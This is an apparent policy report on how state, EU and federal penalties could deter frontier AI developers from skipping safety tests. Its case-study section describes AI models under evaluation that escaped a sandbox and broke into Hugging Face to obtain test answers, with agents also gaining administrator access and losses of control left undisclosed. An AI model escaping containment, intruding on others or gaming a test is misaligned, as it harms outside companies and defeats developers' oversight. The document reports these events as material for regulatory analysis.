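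Other states may lack the staff or the will to enforce their penalties while this state can still enforce its own. Preemption would remove this state's penalty too, so weak enforcement elsewhere is a much better reason to choose a stand-alone penalty. An attorney general's willingness to enforce can also change at the next election, long before the legislature revisits the amount.

### How long the other states might take

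Data-breach notification laws are a useful precedent for how a state law spreads. They require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal information. California's took effect in July 2003, and the last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, acted in 2018, so a legislature that waited for every other state to act would have waited about 15 years.

Most of that delay came from the last states to pass laws. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals, and over twenty states passed breach laws that year. Breach laws therefore reached the twenty states needed in the running example in about two and a half years. A serious AI incident could also lead many states to pass laws quickly.

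Frontier AI laws have spread more slowly than the breach laws did, counting from when California's took effect. If states keep enacting them at the rate of three in two years, they will enact the twentieth in the late 2030s. Three laws are too few for a reliable forecast, but developers now release new models every few months, so they would be under-deterred for many releases even if frontier AI laws spread as fast as the breach laws.

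The comparison with breach laws is probably too optimistic in other ways. Every state had residents whose data a company could lose, and the duty to notify them was easy to understand. A frontier AI law binds a few companies, mostly based in California, and requires technical documents that few voters will read. Breach laws also faced no federal campaign like the one against state AI laws. Congress considered national breach bills for years without passing a general one, so state laws had time to accumulate.

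AI laws could spread faster because states can copy a tested template and the largest developers support versions of it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes OpenAI's lobbying as a state-by-state effort. But states would mostly be copying today's maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

### The European Union as another enforcer

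The European Union can impose much larger penalties than any of the three states. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

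The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them against cyberattacks, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26.

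For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. A 1% chance of paying it would add $3 million to the expected penalty, twice what the three states together add for a first violation. A 3.3% chance would by itself deter the developer from skipping the $10 million test.

The EU's penalties also avoid the risks facing the American ones, because Congress can't preempt the AI Act and the Commission doesn't need to wait for another state to pass a law.

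Relying on the Commission's fines would still be risky. The Commission has had the power to fine developers for four months, and before using it must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. Its record is therefore too short to show how often it will impose fines or how close to the maximum they will be. Fines must also be proportionate to the violation, so a single skipped test might cost a developer far less than 3% of revenue.

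European duties also don't match the American ones exactly. A developer that breaks its own published framework violates state law, but it might have met the EU's requirements in another way. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they might not cover a model used only inside an American laboratory. The state laws do cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU may add no penalty for those violations.

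## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine states have since sued OpenAI over rogue AI agents, though eight of them sued mainly over its chatbot, ChatGPT. No court has ordered OpenAI to pay anything yet, but the episode is the closest thing so far to a test of whether states join in when a frontier developer's safeguards fail.

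### What happened

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

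Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but not affected any other customer-facing models or datasets.

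California alleges that this was part of a pattern. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. If the state's count is right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents before the lawsuit. Not every loss of control breaks a law, but the gap suggests that attorneys general could miss many failures if they relied on what developers choose to publish.

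### Why SB 53 reportedly did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to KQED, only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm qualify, whereas the intrusion exposed data.

SB 53 has one more category of reportable incident, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The category excludes behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED says this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI wanted the models to hack inside the sandbox, not to escape from it. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the state would have to show that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. If the incident fits no category, OpenAI had no duty to report it and can't be penalized under SB 53 for failing to.

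SB 53 also penalizes developers that break their own safety frameworks or mislead the public about catastrophic risk. California alleges that OpenAI did something similar by ignoring its internal policies and making misleading statements about safety. However, those policies may not be part of the published framework, and a statement about sandbox security may not concern a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the intrusion fell outside both the disclosure and the enforcement rules.

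The amendment that OpenAI requested on August 21 would close part of this gap. Developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during testing, such as a model getting past another company's security and exposing that company's confidential information. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

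Even if SB 53 had required a report in July, a developer that hid the break-in would have risked a penalty of only $1 million for the missing report.

### How governments responded

| Date in 2026 | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Fifteen states, led by Iowa | Joint letter to OpenAI |
| August 24 | Alabama | Announced a subpoena |
| September | California | Announced a formal investigation, then served a subpoena on September 30 |
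| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Separate lawsuits, mainly about ChatGPT |
| October 23 | Texas | Lawsuit about ChatGPT's safety |
| November 16 | California | Lawsuit centered on the intrusion |

In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked OpenAI to stop its hacking evaluations until it could show it can run them safely. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. All fifteen were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

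The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then opened an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas also concern possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so its inquiry covers much more than the break-in.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the October lawsuits as separate but part of a coordinated, bipartisan effort. The states mostly accuse OpenAI of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT, but Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse it of creating rogue models that hacked other companies. Some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show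 they are aligned with human values. Such a restriction could cost OpenAI far more than a fine.

*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. Florida had sued in June, before the intrusion. Both cases focus on ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence of how states respond to a failure in testing.

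No other state appears to have followed California with a lawsuit centered on the intrusion. New York and Illinois, the other two states with frontier AI laws, neither signed the letter nor joined the October lawsuits. The states that did act relied mostly on general consumer-protection laws, which states can use without passing their own version of SB 53.

The states did not act independently, either. They all learned about the intrusion from the same public disclosures, and eight sued on the same day. This looks closer to the case in which states move together, where a shared penalty usually works in full or hardly at all.

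### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its tests. The court has not yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

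The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning it interfered with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. California argues that people who use internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

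California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, repayment of money obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, which is the nonprofit part of the organization, and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit part.

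Having to surrender profits doesn't by itself deter violations when punishment is uncertain. In the running example, a developer that gives back its $10 million gain half the time still expects to keep $5 million. The state would have to add a $10 million penalty to remove that expected gain. The profits from unsafe testing would also be hard to identify, since one of the models had not been released and OpenAI was operating at a loss.

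OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected in the press that California was targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to fix the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

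Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, which gives the first point some support. But that doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing. The state also disputes OpenAI's account of its cooperation. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even a state that knows about an incident may therefore have to spend a lot to prove a violation.

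California may also have had unusual leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarizes a POLITICO report that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and required an internal committee to review each model. Most other states have no such agreement to enforce, so California's response is a poor guide to what they would do alone.

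### How California counts violations

The Unfair Competition Law, like SB 53, sets a penalty per violation without defining a violation. California courts decide case by case what counts as one, considering the type of misconduct, the number of victims, and how often the defendant repeated the misconduct.

People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022) shows how high the count of violations can go. California accused the company of deceptively marketing pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, to doctors and patients. The trial judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of a separate false-advertising law. He imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

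An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million. It struck out the violations based on conversations between sales representatives and doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said in each one. The company still had to pay for the deceptive written materials it circulated. A state can therefore count each communication separately if it can prove the content was deceptive.

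The table shows how many violations California would need to reach three totals. The third column assumes that a court penalizes both OpenAI defendants for the same violations, and the fourth uses the lower rate from the Johnson & Johnson case.

| Total penalty | One defendant at $2,500 | Both defendants at $2,500 each | One defendant at $1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 400 | 200 | 800 |
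| $20 million | 8,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| $1 billion | 400,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |

The $20 million total equals the stand-alone penalty in the running example. California alone could collect that much from one defendant for 8,000 violations. Under laws like SB 53, twenty states would each have to collect $1 million to reach the same total.

Whether California can prove that many violations depends on what the court counts:

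| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Each misleading statement received by a Californian, if 1% of residents received one | 390,000 | $975 million | $1.95 billion |

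The first row is the easiest to defend, but it produces a penalty smaller than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Counting each agent or action as a separate violation seems doubtful, because the law punishes business practices, and OpenAI didn't make a separate business decision each time an agent acted.

The last row is closest to the Johnson & Johnson case. The penalty could be enormous, but the 1% is only an illustration. California would have to show which statements were misleading and how many people in the state received them, which may be harder for a blog post about internal testing than for brochures promoting a medical product. A court could also impose less than $2,500 per violation or find the total unconstitutionally excessive.

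A large penalty in this case would therefore probably depend on what OpenAI told the public. If a developer skipped a test and said nothing about it, there might be no misleading statements to count.

### What OpenAI changed before any penalty

By the time California sued, OpenAI had already made or announced several changes:

- It was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access, and adding monitoring, according to its August 26 report.
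- It published that technical report and a separate independent one.
- It notified affected organizations and created a framework for finding and disclosing misaligned behavior, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

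The pause may have cost more than any penalty under SB 53. If it delayed a release by two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about $64 million, based on the earlier estimate of about $32 million a week. But a pause in training may not delay a release by the same amount, and the weekly estimate rested on guesses.

SB 53's fines probably didn't cause these changes, since the law reportedly didn't cover the intrusion. Other state laws are a more plausible cause. The August 3 letter threatened legal action and asked OpenAI to stop the evaluations, and OpenAI published its report about three weeks later. Also in August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over teenagers' social media addiction. If OpenAI saw even a 1% chance of a similar settlement, its expected cost would be $180 million, 120 times the $1.5 million it could expect to pay under the three frontier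 laws for a first violation. Meta's case involved a very different kind of harm, so 1% may be too high.

The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the changes. OpenAI had disclosed its role almost two weeks before the letter arrived. The company may have expected governments to react, but it also had little hope of keeping the incident secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to the FBI.

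OpenAI had strong reasons to improve security whether or not a state could fine it. According to Stanciuc, California alleges that agents obtained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Any company would want to fix that. OpenAI also had to reassure customers and investors, and its researchers may have wanted to slow down for safety reasons.

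All of these motives probably played a part, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much each one mattered. Better evidence would come from developers that had similar breakouts but faced no state lawsuits over them. If they made the same changes, the threat of penalties was probably less important.

### An earlier complaint under SB 53

An allegation in February 2026 fit SB 53 better than the intrusion did but appears to have drawn much less response from governments. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's safety framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework required them for models at its "high" level of cybersecurity risk, which GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach. The safeguards were meant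 to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

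California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty is publicly known. The office may have investigated privately, accepted OpenAI's reading, or decided that suing for $1 million over a disputed sentence wasn't worthwhile. Each explanation would have different implications for deterrence, since there was no violation to punish if OpenAI's reading was right.

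The dispute also shows a weakness in letting developers write their own commitments. A developer that writes an unclear rule can later argue that it never promised the safeguard. Similar laws in more states would add possible penalties, but each state would face the same ambiguity.

| | Midas Project complaint | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged failure | Releasing a model without promised safeguards | Losing control of models during testing |
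| Known outside victim | None | Hugging Face |
| Likely fit with SB 53 | Direct, if the framework required the safeguards | Poor |
| Known state response | No public enforcement action | Letters, subpoenas and lawsuits |

### Whether states would join in again

The response to the intrusion is good evidence that states without frontier AI laws will act against a frontier developer. Fifteen attorneys general signed a letter 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, even though most of their states have no frontier developer to regulate and could have waited for California to act. Arizona's participation in October suggests that the concern was bipartisan. So free-riding does not always keep other states from acting.

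But signing a letter takes little effort. By early December, six of the fifteen states that signed it had filed lawsuits that included claims about rogue agents. A legislature that treated each signature as a future lawsuit would have expected two and a half times as many. Some of the other nine may still sue. Alabama has already issued a subpoena, and Florida and Texas have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

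The intrusion may also have mattered less than the October cases suggest. The eight states had broader complaints about ChatGPT and children, so adding a claim about rogue agents took less work than starting a new case. Without the ChatGPT claims, some of the states might not have sued.

Even if states reliably joined such cases, their penalties wouldn't necessarily add together. OpenAI has not been penalized so far, and it could still lose to several states and pay each of them, win some of the cases, or negotiate one multistate settlement.

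One case is also very weak evidence of how often states join in. If they did so after only 5% of serious failures, there would still be a one in twenty chance that the first failure studied looked like this one. This failure was hardly a random choice either, because it became famous and had an identifiable victim.

Many violations of frontier AI laws would have neither feature. If a developer quietly skips a test and nothing goes wrong, no other company will detect an attack or call the FBI. A violation like that in 2027, when New York and Illinois can also enforce their laws, would better test whether states can share a penalty.

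## Penalty designs that do not rest on a guess about other states

A legislature can't know how many other states will penalize a developer, but it can write its law so that the number matters less. The hypothetical developer still saves $10 million by skipping a test, and each state still has a 0.5 probability of punishing it. A design works if the expected penalty is at least $10 million, and it works well if the expected penalty doesn't rise far above that as more states act.

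### A high maximum with a credit

Under this design, a state sets a stand-alone maximum penalty of $20 million and subtracts anything the developer has already paid another state for the same violation. If no other state acts, the developer expects to pay $10 million and runs the test. If other states adopt the same rule, it becomes more likely that at least one will collect a penalty, but the total never exceeds $20 million. The expected penalty is $17.5 million with three independent states and just under $20 million with ten.

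The first state to win can take all the money, so attorneys general may race. A race brings penalties sooner, which helps because a delayed penalty deters less. But a state in a hurry may settle for too little.

The Clean Water Act makes that problem worse because the order of the cases matters more than the order of the payments. One provision, at issue in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in a case against Smithfield Foods, can bar a federal suit for civil penalties once a state has pursued its own administrative penalty. Under a rule like that, a lenient state's $1 million penalty could block a strict state's $20 million one. Companies therefore have a reason to use an earlier case to avoid a later one. In *United States v. Cargill* (vLex), Cargill asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a pollution suit because Delaware had already sued it for the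 same relief.

A credit subtracts only money the developer has paid. If California settled for $5 million, New York could still seek up to $15 million.

Later states do have less reason to act. If California has collected the full $20 million, New York would spend perhaps $1 million on a case and collect nothing. That does no harm once the developer has paid in full, but states decide whether to investigate long before then, and a state that expects another to collect first may never start. A legislature could let its attorney general recover the cost of the case on top of the penalty, without reducing that amount by what the developer has paid other states. Federal rules for state water-pollution programs (eCFR, *Requirements for enforcement authority*) recommend that states be able to charge violators for the cost of investigations. In the example, recovering case costs would add at most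 $10 million to the developer's total, even if all ten states sued.

To claim the credit, a developer should have to prove how much it paid for the same violation, because a developer that settles several claims for one sum will want to count all of it. A credit in one state's law also doesn't stop other states from adding their own penalties. If a state collected $20 million and California, New York and Illinois then added $1 million each, the developer would pay $23 million, which is a fairly small excess.

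### Penalties tied to revenue or gain

A penalty set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company. The EU's AI Act uses this design, with a maximum of 3%. But no single percentage suits every developer. The $20 million needed in the example is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and 4% for one at the $500 million threshold. At 3%, the smaller developer would face a maximum of $15 million in one state, or $7.5 million in expected penalties, and would skip the test. The larger one would face a maximum of $300 million. If ten states each charged it 3%, it could lose 30% of a year's revenue for skipping one test.

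Revenue is better used to cap a penalty than to calculate it. A law could set the maximum at $20 million or some percentage of revenue, whichever is higher, and let the court choose an amount within it. Revenue-based maximums also need a credit for penalties paid to other states more than any other design does, because the combined total grows quickly as more states add their own penalties.

A penalty tied to gain stays closer to the amount needed to deter violations. Several federal laws already use this kind of penalty, according to a Department of Justice (2025) rule that updates penalty amounts. A contractor that pays kickbacks can owe twice the value of each kickback, plus up to $28,619 per occurrence. An organization that breaks certain rules on government purchasing can owe twice the compensation it received or offered, plus up to about $1.3 million per violation.

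A penalty of twice the gain is exactly enough in the example because the probability of punishment is one half. If the probability were one quarter, the penalty would have to be four times the gain. A legislature could therefore set a higher multiple for violations that are harder to detect.

The multiple also adjusts to gains that the legislature didn't foresee. If skipping the test let a developer release a model a week early and earn $24 million, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a fixed $20 million maximum would produce an expected penalty of $10 million, which is too small to deter the developer. A penalty of twice the gain would be $48 million.

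A developer's gain from an earlier release would be harder to prove than a kickback, because a kickback is a specific sum that someone paid, while a court would have to estimate the gain. To protect the state when its evidence of gain is poor, the law could set the maximum penalty at, for example, $20 million or twice the gain, whichever is higher.

### Daily and escalating penalties

A daily penalty makes a long violation cost more than a short one. It suits duties that a developer can keep breaking, such as the duty to publish a framework or obtain an audit.

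The daily rate matters a great deal. At the $1 million a day in the draft federal bill, the penalty for a violation would reach $20 million in 20 days. At the Clean Water Act's federal maximum, which the eCFR lists as $68,445 a day, it would take 293 days, and at the $1,000 a day that New York charges for a missing disclosure statement, almost 55 years.

The law could also say that a skipped test remains a violation until the developer runs the test or withdraws the model. Without such a sentence, a court might treat the skipped test as a single event on the day of release. The Clean Water Act rules similarly require that states be able to charge the maximum penalty for each day of a continuous violation.

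Some laws cap the total that daily penalties can reach. A federal banking-fraud law allows about $2.5 million a day for a continuing violation, up to about $12.6 million, which a violator reaches on the fifth day. In the example, one state using those amounts would produce an expected penalty of $6.3 million, too little to deter the developer, while three states would produce $18.8 million. The cap therefore makes deterrence depend on other states' penalties, when one state's daily penalty could have been enough without it.

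Penalties can also escalate with each offense. A federal drug law provides a strong version for businesses that recklessly distribute certain laboratory supplies. The maximum for a repeat violation is a fixed sum or double the last penalty imposed, whichever is greater. If the same rule applied to AI, a $1 million maximum would double to $2 million, $4 million, $8 million, $16 million and then $32 million, which is the first amount large enough to deter. With a 0.5 probability of punishment, the developer would skip ten tests on average before it faced that maximum, saving $100 million and paying $31 million in penalties.

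So escalation helps only if it starts high enough and has a clear trigger. Federal immigration law sets separate penalty ranges for an employer's first, second and later orders, so the higher ranges clearly depend on an earlier order. The New York and Illinois AI laws, by contrast, refer only to "subsequent" violations. The immigration ranges also have minimums, so a repeat offender can't negotiate the penalty down to a token amount. A state could also count another state's final judgment as an earlier offense, which would speed up escalation without making it depend on other states.

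### Automatic inflation adjustment

Federal agencies must raise most civil penalties every year in line with consumer prices. The Department of Justice multiplied its penalties by 1.02598 in 2025, so one penalty of $13,946 became $14,308. The same factor would turn a $20 million maximum into about $20.5 million.

The federal formula uses price data from October only. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing that month's figure, and the law allows no substitute. A Labor Department notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains that this cancelled the 2026 adjustment. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts. A state could avoid the problem by naming a second month or index to use if the first is missing.

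Indexing keeps inflation from slowly reducing a penalty's value, but it can't fix a penalty that starts too low. With a $1 million maximum in each of three states, a 2.6% increase would raise the expected penalty from $1.5 million to $1.54 million. Consumer prices are also a poor guide to what a developer gains, since Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by about 14% in October 2026 alone.

### Maximums that step down as other states join

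A legislature that worries about over-deterrence could start with a $20 million maximum and lower it as other states pass laws. If each state divided $20 million by the number of states with penalties, the maximum in each state would be $6.7 million if three states had penalties and $2 million if ten did. The expected total would stay at $10 million.

The formula is based on how many states have passed laws rather than on the penalties they collect. If ten states passed laws and only three enforced them, the expected penalty would be $3 million. A new state law with a very low maximum would also reduce every other state's maximum by a full share. The legislature could instead subtract the other states' actual maximums from its own, so that two laws with $1 million maximums would lower it to $18 million. But it would still be assuming that those states enforce their laws. A credit avoids this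 assumption because it reduces the penalty only after the developer has paid another state.

No state appears to have tried this with AI penalties. The closest provisions let developers follow a federal standard in place of a state one. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A step-down rule could similarly lower the maximum penalty only when another state's enforcement was at least as strong.

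### Laws that wait for other states

A state can also pass a law that takes effect only after other states pass similar ones. Connecticut did this in 2013, when it became the first state to require labels on genetically modified food. Under Justia's *2016 Connecticut General Statutes* (2016), the law would take effect once four other states, including one bordering Connecticut, had passed consistent laws and the northeastern states with such laws had a combined population of more than 20 million.

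Governor Dannel Malloy hoped the law would end up "catalyzing other states to take similar action", according to the Connecticut Governor's Office's *Law Gives Consumers the Right to Know What's in Their Food* (2013). Opponents had warned that a single-state rule would raise food prices or drive products off the shelves. International Business Times' *‘Army of Lobbyists’ Led By Monsanto Helped Neuter GMO Labeling Law* reports that industry lobbyists helped persuade lawmakers to add the conditions.

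The population condition was very hard to meet. Nutritional Outlook's *Connecticut and Maine's GMO-labeling bills are dormant until other states join in* put the combined population of the northeastern states other than New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey at only about 10.9 million, so at least one of those three would have had to act. Maine then passed a law that also depended on other states acting.

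Vermont required labels on genetically modified food without waiting for other states to act. In March 2016, Campbell Soup, General Mills, Kellogg, ConAgra and Mars announced that they would change the labels on their entire product lines, even though Vermont was the country's second-smallest consumer market. CT Mirror (2016) reports that they wanted consistent labels everywhere. Connecticut's law, which had never taken effect, had not changed national companies' plans in over two years. Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a federal one that July, weeks after Vermont's came into force, so acting alone gave no lasting protection against preemption.

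If each state in the AI example sets a $2 million penalty that takes effect once ten states have passed laws, the expected penalty is zero with one or three states and $10 million with ten. This design relies on other states more than any of the others, because the developer can skip every test without penalty until the tenth state passes its law.

### Interstate compacts

An interstate compact is a contract between states that each legislature enacts as law. Members of an AI compact could agree to investigate together, seek one $20 million penalty and divide it. This would end the race to be first, since every member would get a share. If the joint probability of punishment were 0.5, the expected penalty would be $10 million whether three states had joined or ten. Pooling specialists might raise that probability.

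States have used compacts to deal with people who break the law away from home. Members of the Driver License Compact, for example, report traffic convictions to the driver's home state. An AI compact could at least have states share findings against developers, so that a violation in New York would count as a developer's second if its first was in California.

A compact has no effect until a second state joins. Negotiating one could take years, and members can later leave. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts that would increase the states' power at the expense of federal authority, and developers might argue that a joint AI penalty would do this. A state could reasonably pursue a compact, but it needs a stand-alone penalty in the meantime.

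### Federal minimums for state penalties

Congress can stop states from undercutting one another by requiring each to have penalties of a certain size. Two long-running federal programs have tried this, and states resisted matching the federal amounts in both.

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state can run its own workplace-safety program if its standards and enforcement are "at least as effective" as the federal ones. In 2016 the federal regulator, OSHA, raised its penalties for inflation and told these states to keep pace. South Carolina didn't, and in 2022 its maximums were still $70,000 for willful or repeated violations and $7,000 for many others, compared with federal maximums of $145,027 and $14,502.

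OSHA noted the gap in several annual reviews but did not make its first formal finding against South Carolina until 2022, six years after the rule. The same year, it began the process of revoking Arizona's program, partly because Arizona's penalties were low.

South Carolina sued in August 2022. The Governor's Office's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2022) argued that Congress had let OSHA skip public comment when it raised federal penalties, but not when it made demands on the states. It also argued that OSHA had never explained why a state's penalties had to match federal ones to be equally effective.

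No court has decided those questions, so the minimum's legality remains unsettled a decade after OSHA announced it. A judge dismissed the 2022 suit because that year's increase merely applied the 2016 rule. South Carolina challenged the 2016 rule itself in March 2023, but an appeals court held in June 2026 that the state had missed a six-year deadline. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw as *McMaster v. United States Department of Labor*, the state can still raise its arguments in its defense if OSHA tries to enforce the rule.

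The Clean Water Act sets a lower minimum that has held up better. States that run their own permit programs must be able to charge at least $5,000 a day for each violation, though a court can still impose less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed to make states match the federal penalties, but cut the figure after states complained. An environmental group argued that states should have to match, but a federal appeals court upheld the lower figure in 1988, in a decision published by Justia. The court relied partly on a 1987 law in which Congress had said that states needn't match the increased federal amount.

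That minimum is still $5,000. The federal maximum has risen from $25,000 to $68,445 over the same period, so the penalty that states must be authorized to impose has fallen from a fifth of the federal maximum to about a fourteenth. A separate minimum for hazardous waste was $10,000 a day in the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations.

The water rules have two protections that an AI law could copy. States can't require stronger proof of a violation than the EPA would need, which stops them from keeping a high penalty on paper while making it impossible to impose. And where the statute allows, the EPA can sue separately if it thinks a state's penalty was "substantially inadequate".

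A federal minimum of $20 million would deter the developer in the example even if only one state enforced it. With ten states, the expected total would be $100 million unless Congress also required a credit. A $2 million minimum would have the same weakness as any shared penalty. With either minimum, a state would have to wait for Congress to act, and Congress might preempt state penalties instead of raising them.

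### Court orders, audits and limits on deployment

Some sanctions don't accumulate when several states impose them. If one court orders a developer to run a weapons-risk test on a model, the developer has to run it only once, and the result covers the model that everyone uses, so a second state's order for the same test would change nothing. The labeling case suggests that even a small state can affect all users when a company finds it impractical to treat one state differently.

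Rules under the Clean Water Act require that states be able to sue over any "threatened or continuing" violation. A similar power in a frontier AI law would let an attorney general who learned that a developer had skipped a test go to court before the model's release, instead of seeking money afterward. If the developer disobeyed the court's order, the court could punish it for contempt.

Obeying an order to run a skipped test, like surrendering profits, costs a developer only the $10 million it saved. A state that catches the developer half the time therefore still has to add a $10 million penalty, half of what it would need without the order. If no state adds a penalty, the expected cost stays below $10 million however many states issue orders, because the developer has to run the test at most once.

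Orders from different states could also conflict. Courts might require different test methods, for example, so an order should require the safety result and leave the method open where possible.

One state's audits can also help other states enforce their laws. Akerman, a law firm, notes that California and New York have no clear way yet to check whether a developer follows its own framework. But developers will have to publish their Illinois audit reports, and attorneys general in other states can read them. The audits could therefore make punishment more likely in every state with a penalty, at no cost to those states.

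Even if audits raised that probability to 0.9 everywhere, ten states with today's $1 million maximum would produce an expected penalty of only $9 million. A developer could also refuse the audit. If an audit would expose a violation worth $10 million, paying Illinois $1 million for refusing the audit would be cheaper. The duty to get an audit needs a stand-alone penalty or a court order to enforce it.

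Some evidence from workplace safety suggests that inspections and disruption can matter more than fines. John Surma, a lawyer who represents employers, said in Fisher Phillips' *Partner Shares Thoughts on South Carolina's OSHA Challenge with Bloomberg Law* that most employers fear OSHA's effect on their operations and overestimate its ability to inspect them. This is one lawyer's impression, and his clients would prefer lower fines, but it fits the earlier finding that companies respond to what they think a regulator will do.

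A limit on deployment goes further by keeping an unsafe model off the market. New York's bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. If a developer had to show a state a test result before release, it couldn't quietly skip the test, and the probability of punishment would matter much less.

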